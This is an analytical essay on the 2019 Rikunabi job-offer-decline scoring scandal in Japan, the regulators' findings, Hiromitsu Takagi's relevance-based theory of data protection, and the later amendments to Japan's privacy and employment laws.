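# Hiromitsu Takagi on the Rikunabi job-offer-decline scores and profiling

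## What did Rikunabi sell, and what did the authorities find?

Hiromitsu Takagi is a security researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) who writes on data protection law. In slides for a government panel, *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消* (2025), Takagi argued that the core purpose of such law is to ensure that when an organisation evaluates people from data and treats them differently as a result, both the data and the reasoning suit the purpose. He put this ahead of secrecy and personal control over information. The 2019 Rikunabi case is a good test of that view because the product was an evaluation. Rikunabi, a Japanese job site, sold employers scores predicting which students would turn down a job offer. The authorities that intervened acted mostly on grounds other than Takagi's.

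### Graduate hiring and the declined offer

Many Japanese companies hire new graduates once a year. Students look for work while still at university and start their jobs together after they leave. The official calendar at the time allowed companies to begin publicity on 1 March of a student's penultimate year and selection on 1 June of the final year, according to the education ministry's survey of employers, *２０１９年度 就職・採用活動に関する調査（企業）* (2019). Much of this recruiting takes place through job sites. Recruit Career, a company in the Recruit Holdings group, operated one called Rikunabi and opened a separate site for each graduating class. *Ethical Issues Regarding the Use of AI Profiling Services for Recruiting* (Kudo, Arai and Ema, 2020) reports that the 2020 site had 31,564 companies and about 800,000 students.

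A student may receive several job offers and must then decline all but one. Employers lose these students late in the hiring process. Kudo and colleagues explain that replacements are hard to find by then, because most other candidates already hold offers, and that the job market of those years made this harder. The employment rate of students graduating in March 2019 was 97.6%, the second highest since the survey began in 1997. Recruit Career knew of this demand from its own survey, *就職白書 2019* (2019), which found that companies were spending more staff, time and money on graduate hiring, while students had registered an interest in about 27 companies each on average. The problem has continued since the product ended. NLI Research Institute (2024) reported that 63.6% of students in 2024 had declined at least one offer by the time they graduated, against less than half in 2014.

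### The rules in 2019

The Personal Information Protection Commission enforces Japan's general data protection statute, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI). The Act covers information that identifies a living person, and the official guidelines count judgements and evaluations as information. A lecture published by NIBEN (2025), one of Tokyo's bar associations, gives the example of a loyalty rank that a company assigns to a customer. On that reading, a score attached to a named student is clearly personal information, though Kudo and colleagues report a contrary view that a score is an evaluation and not in itself personal information.

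Once a company holds such information in a searchable database, that information counts as personal data under the Act and heavier duties apply. The company must state the purpose for which it uses the information and get the person's consent to use it for anything else. In the 2019 numbering, Article 20 required the company to keep the data secure, and Article 23 required consent, with some exceptions, before the company passed the data to a third party. A contractor that only processes data on a company's behalf does not count as a third party. This exception matters here because Recruit Career supplied the scores under outsourcing contracts.

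### How the service worked

The service started in March 2018 as "Rikunabi DMP Follow". A DMP, or data management platform, pools browsing records for analysis. Recruit Career's own statement of 26 August 2019, *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive regarding “Rikunabi DMP Follow”*, gives the fullest public account, and Kudo and colleagues largely follow it.

Recruit Career built a separate model for each employer. The employer knew which of the previous year's applicants had dropped out of the selection process or declined an offer, and which had accepted. Recruit Career, unlike the employer, had a log of what these people had viewed and done on Rikunabi. By comparing the logs of the two groups, it derived a pattern of behaviour associated with dropping out or declining. It then ran the Rikunabi activity of the employer's current applicants through the model and returned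 a score between 0.0 and 1.0 for each of them, or a blank where it could not calculate one.

Kudo and colleagues also list demographic information among the inputs, and university, faculty and department among the details the two companies shared. Nobody has published the algorithms. Some press reports mentioned artificial intelligence, but Kudo and colleagues suspected something simpler than machine learning.

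Clients received the scores as a report, often with stars in place of numbers. In Recruit Career's sample, a student with a score of 0.1 gets one star, students with 0.23 and 0.4 get two, and students with 0.53 and 0.61 get three. The numbers were not probabilities, and Recruit Career warned that a score of 0.4 did not mean a 40% chance of declining.

In March 2019, Recruit Career and the employer changed how they confirmed that they were referring to the same student. Until February they used cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning browser. Slides published by JAAA (2021), the trade body of Japan's advertising agencies, show how cookies can track a browser across many unrelated sites. An advertising company places a tag on each site, every visit sends the same cookie back to the company's server, and the server links the visits. It can record, for example, that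 the same browser looked at running shoes one evening and removal firms the next. The record is tied to a code rather than a name, which is partly why companies regarded the practice as tolerated.

Rikunabi's first version worked roughly like this. The employer assigned each applicant an ID and sent it to Recruit Career with cookie information. Recruit Career matched the cookies to find the same browser's activity on Rikunabi, calculated a score and sent it back with the ID. Recruit Career didn't need to know applicants' names, but the employer could quickly match each score to a name by looking up the ID in its own list.

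In a research report, *安全かつ透明な個別化のためのプライバシ保護データマイニング*, Hiromi Arai, who co-wrote the 2020 paper with two others, criticised Recruit Career for describing the information as unable to identify anyone while giving it to a company that could identify people from it. The EFF, an American digital rights group, called such arrangements "data-laundry" schemes. Both criticisms seem to describe what happened accurately. It was less clear whether the arrangement broke the law at the time, because the law required consent to a transfer only if the data were personal data, and Recruit Career maintained that the data were not personal while it held them. A 2020 amendment addressed this gap.

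From March 2019, employers sent Recruit Career the minimum needed to identify each candidate, such as a name. Recruit Career combined this with its Rikunabi data and returned a score for each identified candidate. It accepted that this second version needed consent, and rewrote its privacy policy to obtain it. Toshiyuki Takeda of Kwansei Gakuin University, in *リクナビ事案の概要と教育分野への示唆*, judged the second version the more serious problem for data protection. That is fair under the 2019 Act, but very little had changed for students, because in both versions the employer received a prediction about a person it could name, without the student's knowledge.

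The outsourcing contracts raised another difficulty in the second version. According to Kudo and colleagues, some experts thought Recruit Career should have kept the personal information it received from one client (they give Toyota as an example) separate from what it received from others. Takeda also suspected that the matching went beyond what a contractor may do.

### What the figures count

Thirty-eight companies signed contracts, but according to Recruit Career only 34 of them received scores. The press first reported 38 buyers, and *リクナビ事件のその後* (Takechi, 2023) repeats that number.

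Recruit Career used the data of 74,878 students to calculate scores. These were 12,330 of the roughly 790,000 members of Rikunabi 2019 and 62,548 of the roughly 820,000 members of Rikunabi 2020. The Rikunabi 2019 class went through the main hiring season in 2018, when only the cookie version existed.

The figure that made the headlines, 7,983, is much narrower. It counts members of Rikunabi 2020 whose scores went to employers without the necessary consent. Rikunabi asked students to agree to its privacy policy on several screens, and in March 2019 it mistakenly left the old text on some of them. As a result, students who had applied to a client company but had not since used a function such as booking an information session never saw the new version. The figure excludes the 2019 class and the other 54,565 students from the 2020 class.

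The other students had agreed to a text that Recruit Career meant to show everyone. It said that the company might use registered information and activity history to provide employers with "information that supports recruiting activities", and that this would not be for selection. It did not mention predictions, let alone a prediction that the student would decline a job offer. The 7,983 are therefore only the students who did not see this vague notice. That figure is a poor measure of how many students did not know about the predictions, which was probably nearly all of them.

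The evidence on price is thinner. Takeda gives 4 to 5 million yen per contract per year. Japan Press Weekly's *Online job information site operator instructed on privacy abuse* (2019), from a news service close to the Japanese Communist Party, gives a total of at least 130 million yen from the 34 clients. That total works out to a little under 4 million yen per client, which is reasonably close to Takeda's figure, and about 1,700 yen per student scored.

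### What the Commission found

The Commission questioned Recruit Career on 9 July 2019. Recruit Career decided to suspend the service on 31 July, and the newspaper Nihon Keizai Shimbun broke the story the next day. At that point the company said only that it was pausing the service until it had worked out a better explanation for students. On 2 August it discovered the faulty screens, and on 4 August it decided to end the service for good. It then asked its clients to delete the data and set up a page where students could check whether it had scored them.

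On 26 August the Commission issued a recommendation, the first in its history according to MLex's *Recruit Career receives Japan privacy commission's first corrective recommendation for data misuse* (2019), together with guidance, a milder measure. (Recruit's English statements call these an "admonishment" and a "directive".) It gave three reasons for the recommendation:

- Recruit Career had designed the service without considering how the law applied to exchanging personal data with clients, in breach of Article 20.
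- It had no system able to prevent, notice or correct the failure over consent, which also breached Article 20.
- It had passed on the personal data of 7,983 people without consent, in breach of Article 23.

The guidance concerned the wording of the privacy policy, which the Commission found unclear. Kudo and colleagues point out that the Commission may have meant either the text that students actually saw or the text that Recruit Career had intended them to see. If it meant the intended text, even the students who counted as having consented had not received a proper explanation.

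Recruit Career attributed the problems mostly to internal procedure. It said the service bypassed the usual checks because it was a trial product. One department drafted the new privacy policy and another put it on the site, but no one was responsible for the whole. The parent company's lawyers did not review the product sufficiently. The company also admitted to a "lack of understanding students' point of view", which is closer to what had angered people.

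The Commission issued a second round of measures on 4 December, after it had finished investigating everything the August measures left out. This time its recommendation went to both Recruit Career and its parent, Recruit, which had entrusted Recruit Career with the business. The lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe summarised the terms in slides for a ministry panel, *AI利活用の視点からみたリクナビ事例について* (2020). The companies had to build legal review into the design of new products and describe a product as specifically as possible when telling people why they were collecting information. Recruit also had to supervise its contractors properly.

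Sanbe reports that the Commission also investigated 37 client companies, and that its guidance to companies using the service faulted them for not properly telling applicants how their information would be used and for not properly examining the law before sending applicants' data outside the company. Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Admonishment and Administrative Directive from the Personal Information Protection Commission* (2019) confirms that Recruit was itself a client and received guidance in that capacity too. The clients' role tends to get less attention than it deserves, since the employers had power over the students' applications and had supplied half of the data.

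None of these measures was a fine, and Recruit Holdings expected no significant effect on its results. In a passage of the August recommendation that Sanbe quotes, the Commission wrote that the information Recruit Career handled could sway the lives of students. But the grounds that Recruit Career and Sanbe report all concern consent, notice, security and supervision, not the accuracy of the scores or whether a student's clicks were a fair basis for them.

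### What the labour authorities found

The Tokyo Labour Bureau, a local office of the labour ministry, acted on 6 September after finding that the service violated a different statute, the Employment Security Act, which regulates those who bring workers and employers together. Recruit Holdings' *Administrative Directive from the Tokyo Labor Bureau to Recruit Career Co., Ltd* (2019) lists the bureau's instructions: check all job advertising and job placement for compliance and correct what is wrong, respond to the students whose information went into the scores, and run both businesses in keeping with their primary purpose.

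Kudo and colleagues read the last instruction as a reminder that an intermediary owes something to both sides, whereas Recruit Career had used what it learned from students to serve employers. They also find the guidance ambiguous because the bureau did not settle whether a decline score counts as a "secret" that the Act protects. They think it may well count, because a student who is wavering over an offer has good reason to keep that from the company that made it.

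The ministry was also stricter about consent than the Commission, if Japan Press Weekly's report is accurate. It judged that most students had accepted the privacy policy because they had no other choice, since Rikunabi was so dominant that more than 90% of job seekers were said to use it. If that is right, fixing the faulty screens would not have made the service acceptable.

The ministry wrote to the rest of the industry in the same month, asking everyone who publishes job information to act properly. The following February, the trade association held a seminar on the subject, where a Recruit Career executive reported on the bureau's guidance, according to the association's *『求人メディア適正化セミナー』開催報告* (2020). The bureau had by then issued further guidance to Recruit Career, Recruit and others on 11 December.

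### What employers did with the scores

Recruit Career maintained that the scores were not used in deciding whom to hire. Clients had to agree not to use them for selection, and sales staff checked how each client used them, before and after delivery.

The clients' explanations are consistent with this. Honda was the first to be named, on 9 August, followed by others including Toyota, YKK, Mitsubishi Electric, Aflac and Resona. Kudo and colleagues counted 13 companies that said they had used the scores to follow up with applicants and candidates. Mitsubishi Electric said it had analysed the behaviour of people who declined, and the Daiwa Institute of Research group said it was testing the technology for later use in recruitment. Takeda supposes that some employers also used the scores to forecast how many recruits would turn up, and adjusted their hiring plans to match.

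All of this comes from companies explaining themselves during a scandal. It may be true, but I would not put it more strongly than that, because the service also covered students who did not yet have an offer.

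## What does Takagi's view say was wrong with the scores?

On Takagi's theory, the most important question about the case is whether any employer turned a student away because of a score, and that remains unclear. On 17 May 2019, less than three months before the scandal broke, he told the Commission that the word "profiling" invites misunderstanding. In slides for the coming review of the APPI, *個人情報保護法3年ごと見直しに向けた意見* (2019), he argued that the problem is using an inference about a person to select individuals, not making the inference. He added that a company can select people without inferring anything, for instance by their actual age.

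Those slides came before the case, and Takagi does not name Rikunabi in the January 2025 slides, where he sets out the theory at length. He may have judged the case elsewhere. The verdicts below apply his general theory to the facts about the scores and are not his own statements.

### Decisions, data and logic

Takagi uses "decision" to mean treating one person differently from others, in a way that affects that person, because of an evaluation made from data. The data suit the decision's purpose only if every item is relevant to that purpose and as accurate, complete and current as it requires. The logic, meaning the formula that produces the evaluation and the criteria for acting on it, must also suit the purpose.

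Takagi gives the example of a lender that infers a customer's favorite genre from their music-player history and uses it to set their credit limit. Even if fans of one genre do repay less often, he considers the genre irrelevant, because relevance requires a logical link between the data and the purpose, and a correlation does not establish one. He borrows the phrase "rational link" from the British data protection regulator. For Takagi, discrimination in this field means making a decision based on irrelevant data, even if nobody dislikes the people affected. He compares the test to the constitutional rule that a law may treat citizens differently only if the trait it singles out is rationally related to a legitimate aim.

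Most familiar data protection rules then become means of prevention. Data suited to one decision are often unsuitable for another, so the law restricts reuse. It restricts transfers because nobody can be sure what the recipient will do with the data, and it requires security because a leak would defeat the restriction on transfers. It lets people see and correct their records because they are well placed to notice mistakes. Takagi ranks confidentiality and freedom from unwanted solicitation lower still, as interests the law protects incidentally.

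The grounds the Commission gave in August, security and consent to transfer, are among these preventive rules. On Takagi's theory, the breaches mattered because they let predictions reach companies that could act on them unfairly. Kudo and colleagues instead describe the scandal as a breach of students' trust through the sale of their data, but Takagi's theory does not treat the sale as a wrong in itself.

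### The sources Takagi claims

Takagi says this is the original meaning of data protection law and that Japanese scholars have missed it for 50 years. He makes this argument in a long series of articles, *個人情報保護から個人データ保護へ*, which draws on Western literature of that period.

The oldest of his main sources is a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW). It is best known for five principles of fair information practice, but Takagi points out that none of them is a data quality principle. He finds that principle in one of the report's detailed safeguards, which requires an organisation to keep its data accurate, complete, timely and pertinent enough for decisions about a person's rights or opportunities to be accurate and fair. The US Privacy Act of 1974 replaced "pertinence" with "relevancy".

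The committee also warned against "statistical stereotyping", or assuming that each member of a statistically defined group will behave as predicted for the group as a whole. It thought an organisation could, in theory, avoid the harm by telling people that it had labelled them a risk and letting them contest the label. But it expected this to be difficult where the organisation had a large stake in predicting each customer's behaviour, much like the stake Rikunabi's clients had 45 years later in predicting whether applicants would decline job offers.

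The rest of the argument comes from two European writers. Paul Sieghart, who influenced Britain's 1984 data protection law, wrote in 1976 that a system poses little risk to privacy if it uses the right data for the right purpose and gives the right information only to the right people. The right data had to be accurate, complete, relevant and timely. Jon Bing, a Norwegian delegate to the talks that produced the 1980 OECD privacy guidelines, defined data protection as protecting a person's interests when someone uses data about them in a decision that might affect them. One of those interests was that the decision-maker should have all the relevant data and leave out anything irrelevant, misleading or old.

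The OECD guidelines put relevance first in their data quality principle. Takagi says this requirement was lost when JIPDEC, a Japanese information-processing body, translated the principle as a requirement that organisations use data within the scope of their stated purpose. He finds no relevance requirement in Japanese law either. If he is right, the Commission had no rule in 2019 that directly let it ask whether clicks were a fair basis for a score.

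These sources show that fair decisions were a founding concern and that people worried about predictive labels long before machine learning, but they give weaker support to Takagi's ranking. Under one of the HEW committee's five principles, people must be able to prevent their information from being used for a new purpose without their consent. Bing lists confidentiality and openness as interests in their own right, and the OECD principle refers to the purposes of data without mentioning decisions. Takagi can explain consent and confidentiality as means or side benefits, but that is his interpretation, and someone who starts from personal control could quote some of the same documents.

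### Sixty students out of a hundred

Suppose 100 of last year's applicants shared a browsing pattern, and 60 of them declined their offers. This year another 100 applicants show the same pattern, and the employer treats them all as likely decliners. If they behave as last year's students did, the employer misjudges 40 of them. The records of the pages they viewed may be accurate, and the model may be right about the group. But stereotyping the applicants this way is a logical mistake, because it treats the group's rate as if it were a fact about each member.

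The scores may still reduce the employer's mistakes. Suppose there is a second group of 100 applicants with a different pattern, of whom 20 will decline. Without scores, an employer that expects everyone to accept is wrong about 80 of the 200 students. With the scores, it is wrong about 60: the 40 in the first group who would have accepted and the 20 in the second who will decline. But those 40 students are now wrongly labeled as likely to decline. A company could sensibly pay for the scores anyway, so the fact that companies did pay is little evidence of whether the scores were fair.

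A better model would mislabel fewer people, but Takagi gives no error rate at which a decision becomes acceptable. Nobody could have worked out the real error rate from Rikunabi's scores, because they were not probabilities. Students also could not use the HEW committee's remedy of contesting a label, because they did not know they had been labeled.

On this view, it was not wrong to study last year's applicants. *CNIL's Misunderstanding of "Statistical Purposes" under the GDPR* (2026), which Takagi drafted with AI tools, criticises the French data protection authority. It argues that building a model is a form of statistics, and that people come to harm when someone applies the model to an individual. Takagi also rejects the excuse that a decision concerns only a group. An insurer that charges everyone in a postcode more is making a decision about each policyholder based on that person's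 address. By the same reasoning, an employer that marks down everyone with a certain browsing pattern has made a decision about each student.

### Was browsing relevant to hiring?

Inaccuracy and irrelevance are separate complaints. If 95 of the 100 students had declined, the employer would have misjudged only five, but it would still have to explain what the students' browsing had to do with the decision.

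If the purpose is to find people who will do the job well, browsing has no obvious link to it. An employer can't tell from a student's visit to a rival's page whether the student can sell insurance or design an engine. Using the score for that purpose is like the lender's use of musical genres, and is wrong under Takagi's theory.

An employer could answer that hiring also means filling posts, and that a candidate who declines does not fill one. This case is harder than the lender's. Some of the browsing data might pass Takagi's test, because there is an understandable reason why a student who spends weeks reading about banks is less likely to join a car maker. But Recruit Career's method of comparing logs can pick up any difference between decliners and the rest, whether or not there is a reason for it. If decliners happened to browse late at night, a model could rate this year's late-night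 browsers as more likely to decline, which would be the same problem as in the music example.

The demographic inputs raise the same problem. Graduates of a famous university may decline offers more often because more employers want them, but a particular graduate may want this job. Marking that person down because of their university is the kind of statistical stereotyping the HEW committee had in mind.

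Takagi would test each input separately. In *Digital Omnibus, Scope and Relevance* (2025), an English essay that he generated with ChatGPT and published with his prompts, he writes that every category of data used in a decision must have a rational link to the decision's purpose. Nobody outside the companies can apply this test to Rikunabi's algorithms, because they are unpublished. The test is also vague. People can invent a plausible explanation for many correlations, and Takagi does not say how good the explanation must be for a correlation to count as a rational link. My examples of the banks and the late browsing are easy to classify, but many real inputs would fall between them.

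### If the score only decides whom to call

Takagi's theory applies to the scores even if every client kept its promise not to use them for selection. He defines a decision as treating people differently, and an employer does this when it telephones one student and not another because of a score.

If the purpose is to persuade students who are wavering, relevance is much easier to show, because signs of wavering are plainly relevant. A mistake also does less harm, since a student whom the employer misjudges gets an unnecessary phone call or misses a friendly one. In the 2025 essay, Takagi stresses decisions that affect a person's legal or social position, including employment decisions, and a single call would rarely affect either.

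A score supplied for follow-up calls can also influence hiring decisions. Takechi emphasises that the predictions went to companies that were still selecting applicants. A recruiter who has seen one star or three beside a name may remember it at the next interview, regardless of the contract. Takagi's preventive rules exist for this situation, in which data acceptable for one purpose can easily be used for another. On his theory, then, follow-up calls were a defensible use of the scores, but giving them to the people who also chose whom to hire was dangerous.

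Takagi's theory addresses the call itself less fully. Takeda saw the case as a problem of manipulating individuals as well as selecting them. A student may not want an employer to know that they are hesitating, or to press them while they are. Takagi can count this as an interest in confidentiality or in refusing solicitation, but he ranks both as secondary, which may look wrong to a student under pressure to accept an offer.

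Employers could also have added up the scores to forecast how many recruits would arrive. Takagi's theory is less strict about this use, because a forecast of, say, 80 acceptances does not treat any student differently from the others. Takagi says in the January 2025 slides that turning profiling results into statistics carries no risk, provided that the law prevents the results from being used in decisions about individuals.

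### The European comparison

Takagi reads the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the same way. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. Takagi thinks the regulation's name for this, "data minimisation", is misleading because adequate data can mean more data, such as a fuller record of income before a bank refuses a loan. An employer worried about a declined offer might have done better to ask the student than to rely on a log of clicks.

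People who worry about profiling more often turn to Article 22, which gives a right not to be subject to certain decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Takagi regards this as a special rule for a small number of cases. He reads Article 5(1)(c) as applying whenever someone uses personal data in a decision, however much of the work a human does.

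A recruiter using a service like Rikunabi's who weighed a score along with an interview would probably fall outside Article 22. One who rejected every low-rated applicant without further thought might fall under it, since the EU guidelines say that a token human check does not count as human involvement. On Takagi's reading, though, both recruiters would have to show that the data behind the score were relevant.

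### Yamamoto's objection

In *プロファイリングの法的諸論点（試論）* (2017), Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional scholar at Keio University, places the harm earlier, when a company infers sensitive information. The APPI requires consent to acquire such information, but a company can get round this by inferring from harmless-looking data that someone is pregnant, depressed or on the political left. Yamamoto argues that the law should treat some AI profiling of this kind as acquiring the information, even if the inference is wrong. He cites a 1964 Tokyo judgment that an account of someone's private life can invade privacy if people would reasonably take it for the truth.

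Takagi replies in the January 2025 slides that the problem is the systematic decision, not the inference or the generation of information. The age example from 2019 supports him, because an employer that screens out everyone over 30 may treat people unfairly without inferring anything. His position also lets him avoid condemning every guess that a company makes about its customers but never acts on.

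Takagi's and Yamamoto's views differ on a score that an employer receives and reads but never uses. For Takagi, this creates a risk that justifies rules on transfer, but the central harm has not happened. On Yamamoto's reasoning, the inference can already be a harm. His specific proposal would not obviously cover Rikunabi, since an intention to decline a job offer is not like an illness or a political belief. But his reasoning does apply, because a hesitating student has something to lose as soon as the employer finds out. I think Takagi is right that the worst harm does not require inference, but that does not show that inference is harmless.

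Yamamoto's second objection is closer to Takagi's view. He imagines a student whom a company rejects because of an AI prediction. The student cannot find out why, and wonders whether an old "like" on social media was to blame. Other companies using the same system also reject the student, and years later a bank refuses the student a loan. Yamamoto objects that such systems judge people by the probabilities of a group and deny them opportunities in advance, which he thinks conflicts with the constitutional principle of respect for the individual.

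This is close to the HEW committee's worry about stereotyping, but Takagi would allow more. He accepts that an insurer may set premiums by risk category if the category is relevant and a customer can challenge it. A decline score built entirely from relevant data might therefore satisfy him. Yamamoto would still ask whether the employer had looked at the student as a person.

Takagi and Yamamoto agree to a surprising degree about the structure of the law. Yamamoto credits Takagi with observing that people originally feared the gathering and analysis of their data. He compares Japanese law to a castle with carefully built moats, such as the limits on transfer, and an undefended keep. Yamamoto puts profiling in the keep. Takagi could accept the comparison but would put the decision there instead.

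### The missing cases

In his January 2025 slides, Takagi writes that consumers should be demanding the right to refuse decisions based on irrelevant data. He says the United States and Europe had many such cases in the 1970s, but Japan had no opportunity to understand the problem, perhaps because self-regulation took hold before any cases arose. This is hard to reconcile with using Rikunabi as the model case for his theory, because he wrote it more than five years after the Rikunabi scandal.

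He may have meant cases in which a decision demonstrably hurt someone, and the published findings on Rikunabi do not identify a student who lost a job because of a score. Or he may have thought that Japan learned the wrong lesson from the case, since the authorities treated it mainly as a matter of consent and procedure. The first reading fits his words better, though "self-regulation" is too favorable a term, because Recruit Career suspended the service only after the Commission had questioned it.

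In the same slides, Takagi discusses the Suica case when defending his own record. In 2013 the railway company JR East supplied data from its Suica travel cards to Hitachi for marketing reports about stations. Shiori Iguchi (2021), in *AI を活用するマーケティングと消費者のプライバシー問題*, notes that some people considered the Rikunabi case more serious. Takagi's theory gives a reason to agree. He did not object to the Suica project's statistical purpose, whereas Rikunabi produced an evaluation of each student for a company with power over that student's application. However, the Rikunabi case is an incomplete illustration of his theory because there is no documented decision based on the scores.

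## How did the case change the law, and what part did Takagi play?

Japan's parliament, the Diet, changed two laws after the Rikunabi case without waiting for proof that a student had missed out on a job because of a score. Its 2020 amendment of the APPI dealt largely with the way the first, cookie-based version of the scoring had avoided the need for consent. Takagi had complained about the underlying gap in the law two years before the scandal. The case's influence on lawmakers is well documented, but Takagi's own influence cannot be shown.

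### How a score could travel without consent

The APPI's definition of personal information, which Eiko Sekiguchi quotes in a doctoral thesis, *日本の個人情報政策における「保護」と「活用」* (2024), includes names as well as information that the holder can easily combine with other information to identify someone. Hinako Sugiyama, a lead author of the EFF's 2021 post on the case, explains that the official guidelines applied this by asking whether the company holding the data could readily make the match in the ordinary course of its business. If it needed another company's records to do so, the data were not personal data in its hands, and it could pass them on without consent. This sender-based test takes no account of what the recipient knows.

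Sugiyama also describes a division of labor that suited the test. Recruit Career gave browsing records, without students' names, to a sister company, Recruit Communications, which calculated the scores. Recruit Communications collected applicant IDs and the employers' cookies through a web survey that employers asked applicants to fill in, so it never received their names.

Suppose one line of the file that Recruit Communications sent back to an employer read "applicant 1043, score 0.61". Recruit Communications could not tell who applicant 1043 was, because only the employer had the list. Under the old law, the line was therefore not personal data when it was sent, and the rule requiring consent to a transfer did not apply. Once the employer looked up 1043 and found a student called Sato, the score was plainly personal information, but the employer was receiving it, not passing it on. Neither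 company had to ask Sato for consent, because the APPI gives people a say almost only when a company transfers their data or changes what it uses them for, as Taro Komukai, a professor at Chuo University, notes in slides for the labour ministry, *個人情報保護法制の概要と職業安定法との関係* (2021).

This reasoning treats two companies in the same group as unrelated. Recruit Career knew the name behind each Rikunabi cookie and had hired Recruit Communications to do the work. The word "easily" left room to argue that, if the knowledge of both companies counted, the match was easy and the data had been personal all along.

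According to Takechi, the Commission said in its December 2019 measures that Recruit Career had known employers could identify the students, and had avoided asking for their consent on the grounds that it could not identify them itself. The Commission called this an extremely inappropriate way round the purpose of the law. Getting round a law's purpose does not necessarily break its rules, and the Commission published its outline for reforming the Act in the same month.

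### The rule on person-related information

The Diet passed the amendment in June 2020, and it took effect in April 2022. Article 31, as it is now numbered, covers person-related information, meaning information about a living person that does not identify that person to its holder. If a company expects a third party to acquire such information as personal data, it must confirm that the person has consented before passing the information on.

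Recruit Communications still cannot name applicant 1043, and under the new rule the line is still not personal data while the company holds it. But because the company knows that the employer has the list, it must now confirm, before sending the score, that Sato has agreed to let the employer acquire it. Sugiyama likewise concludes that the scheme as a whole would now be illegal without that confirmation.

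The Diet kept the sender-based test and added an exception for cases where the sender expects the recipient to be able to identify the person. If Recruit Communications sent the same line to a research company that had no list of applicants and no means of getting one, Article 31 would not require consent. The article also would not apply if a company used the information itself without sending it to anyone. It changed nothing for the second version of the service, which already needed consent.

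The new duty also concerns only whether the person agreed. A sender can comply with Article 31 by confirming consent to a score that is wrong, or to one based on browsing that has nothing to do with the job. Article 31 relies on the usual kind of consent under the APPI, and Komukai reports a common complaint that companies may obtain such consent in sweeping terms and often explain too little.

### Improper use, and what companies must now explain

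Another new provision, now Article 19, deals more directly with how scores are used. It forbids companies to use personal information in a way that risks encouraging or inducing illegal or unjust acts. Takechi explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, an "unjust" act can be one that breaks no specific law but conflicts with a law's purpose or with public order and that society would not accept as proper. Under the same guidelines, whether there is a "risk" depends partly on what the company knew or could foresee when it used the information.

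In one of the guidelines' examples, a company breaches Article 19 by using personal information it obtained through recruitment to discriminate illegally, and without good reason, solely because of an attribute such as sex or nationality. In another, a company supplies personal information when it can foresee that the recipient will illegally pass it on. Takechi combines the two and suggests that a recruitment service could breach Article 19 by selling job seekers' profiles to a client when it can foresee that the client will use them to discriminate illegally.

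It is much less clear how Article 19 applies when nobody intends to discriminate. Takechi is unsure whether it covers a badly made model that happens to give some group unfairly low ratings. The hiring example is narrow because it involves illegal treatment based solely on a particular attribute. Rejecting a student for browsing late at night would fail Takagi's relevance requirement, but it does not resemble that example. Article 19 also refers to personal information. If Recruit Communications really held none in the first version, the ban would not have applied to it, though it would have applied to the employer.

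The Commission also revised its guidelines on how companies must describe their purposes, which may matter more in everyday practice. A company that analyses people's behaviour or interests must now describe its purpose well enough for them to foresee what it will do. According to the accompanying questions and answers, it must disclose the analysis itself as well as the use of the results. The guidelines give the example of a company that announces it will analyse people's activity history, calculate a credit score and supply that score to third parties. Rikunabi's promise of "information that supports recruiting activities" would fall well short of this. Takechi thinks a company with such a vague purpose could be using data beyond its stated purpose, or even acquiring them by improper means.

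The amendment also lets people ask a company to stop using their data, or to erase them, whenever the use is likely to harm their rights or legitimate interests. Previously they could do so only if the company had broken certain rules. Takechi thinks this would help someone whom a faulty profile had unintentionally put at a disadvantage, even if Article 19 did not. People can also ask to see companies' records of transfers. But they must first suspect something, and Takechi points out that the law still does not make companies explain how they produced a profile, so a worker can hardly tell whether it is accurate or fair.

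The maximum fine for a company that disobeys an order from the Commission rose from 300,000 yen to 100 million yen. The higher fine would not have applied to Recruit Career in 2019, because the Commission issued recommendations and guidance, not orders.

### What officials said they had learned

Besides the timing, an official's statement links the case to the amendment. On 4 June 2020, the head of the Commission's secretariat answered questions about profiling and the Rikunabi case in an upper house committee. In the reply, which Takechi quotes, the official listed wider rights to have data erased and its use stopped, the ban on improper use, access to transfer records and, last, consent for information expected to become personal data once the recipient holds it. The official then said that "this" was a provision included as a lesson of Rikunabi.

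In the Japanese, "this" most naturally refers to the last item, the consent rule, but Takechi treats all four items as part of the response. The lawyer Ryoji Mori supports the narrower reading in *外部送信に関する規制と消費者問題のドグマ* (2024), his slides for a government consumer panel, where he calls Rikunabi the direct trigger for the rule on person-related information. We can safely attribute that rule to the case. The evidence for the other three is weaker, although the responsible minister presented all four to the same committee as a first step in addressing the concerns about profiling.

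The minister also said the government would go on to consider profiling as a whole. Sekiguchi notes that profiling was already on the list of tasks for the next revision when the government prepared the 2015 amendment, yet there was still no rule on it after the Diet amended the Act again in 2021. The Rikunabi case led the Diet to act on one route by which data reached employers, but much less on the practice of predicting what people will do.

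### The change to employment law

The labour ministry had taken a harder line from the start. In a notice to the industry on 6 September 2019, which Komukai quotes, it addressed services that tell an employer about a student's job search, including the student's interest in other companies, before the employer has decided whether to hire. The ministry said this would weaken students' position and discourage them from looking freely for work if they did not know about it, and had not consented or had no real choice. It added that consent would not necessarily solve the problem, that such a service might violate the Employment Security Act, and that companies should not run one.

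This objection does not depend on cookies, names or who can identify whom. It comes closer than Article 31 to explaining why students were upset. It is limited, though, because the passage refers to information supplied before the hiring decision, while the decline scores also covered students who already had offers.

The statute itself lagged behind the notice. The text that Komukai reproduces applied its personal-information rules to employment agencies, employers and recruiters, but did not name websites that only publish job information. Recruit Career ran a placement business as well as Rikunabi, which probably explains how the Tokyo Labour Bureau could find a violation in 2019.

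The Diet closed this gap in 2022, effective that October. Job sites that collect information about job seekers must now state their purpose, keep to it, protect job seekers' secrets, and not disclose personal information without good reason. Under the ministry's guidelines, a site that wants consent to go beyond its purpose must explain the request in detail and may not make agreement a condition of using the service. This addresses a complaint the ministry reportedly made in 2019, that students had accepted Rikunabi's policy because they had no alternative.

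Under the guidelines, these businesses should also keep personal information accurate and up to date, as far as their purpose requires. This covers two parts of the data quality principle, but not relevance, the part Takagi cares about most. Under a separate provision, job sites must try to publish the main factors they use to rank vacancies or job seekers, but they do not have to reveal the formula.

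Takechi is disappointed by the result. The Employment Security Act exists to protect job seekers, yet he thinks its revision did not go as far as the APPI's. The advisory council behind the revision postponed discussion of artificial intelligence and matching algorithms.

### What Takagi had written beforehand

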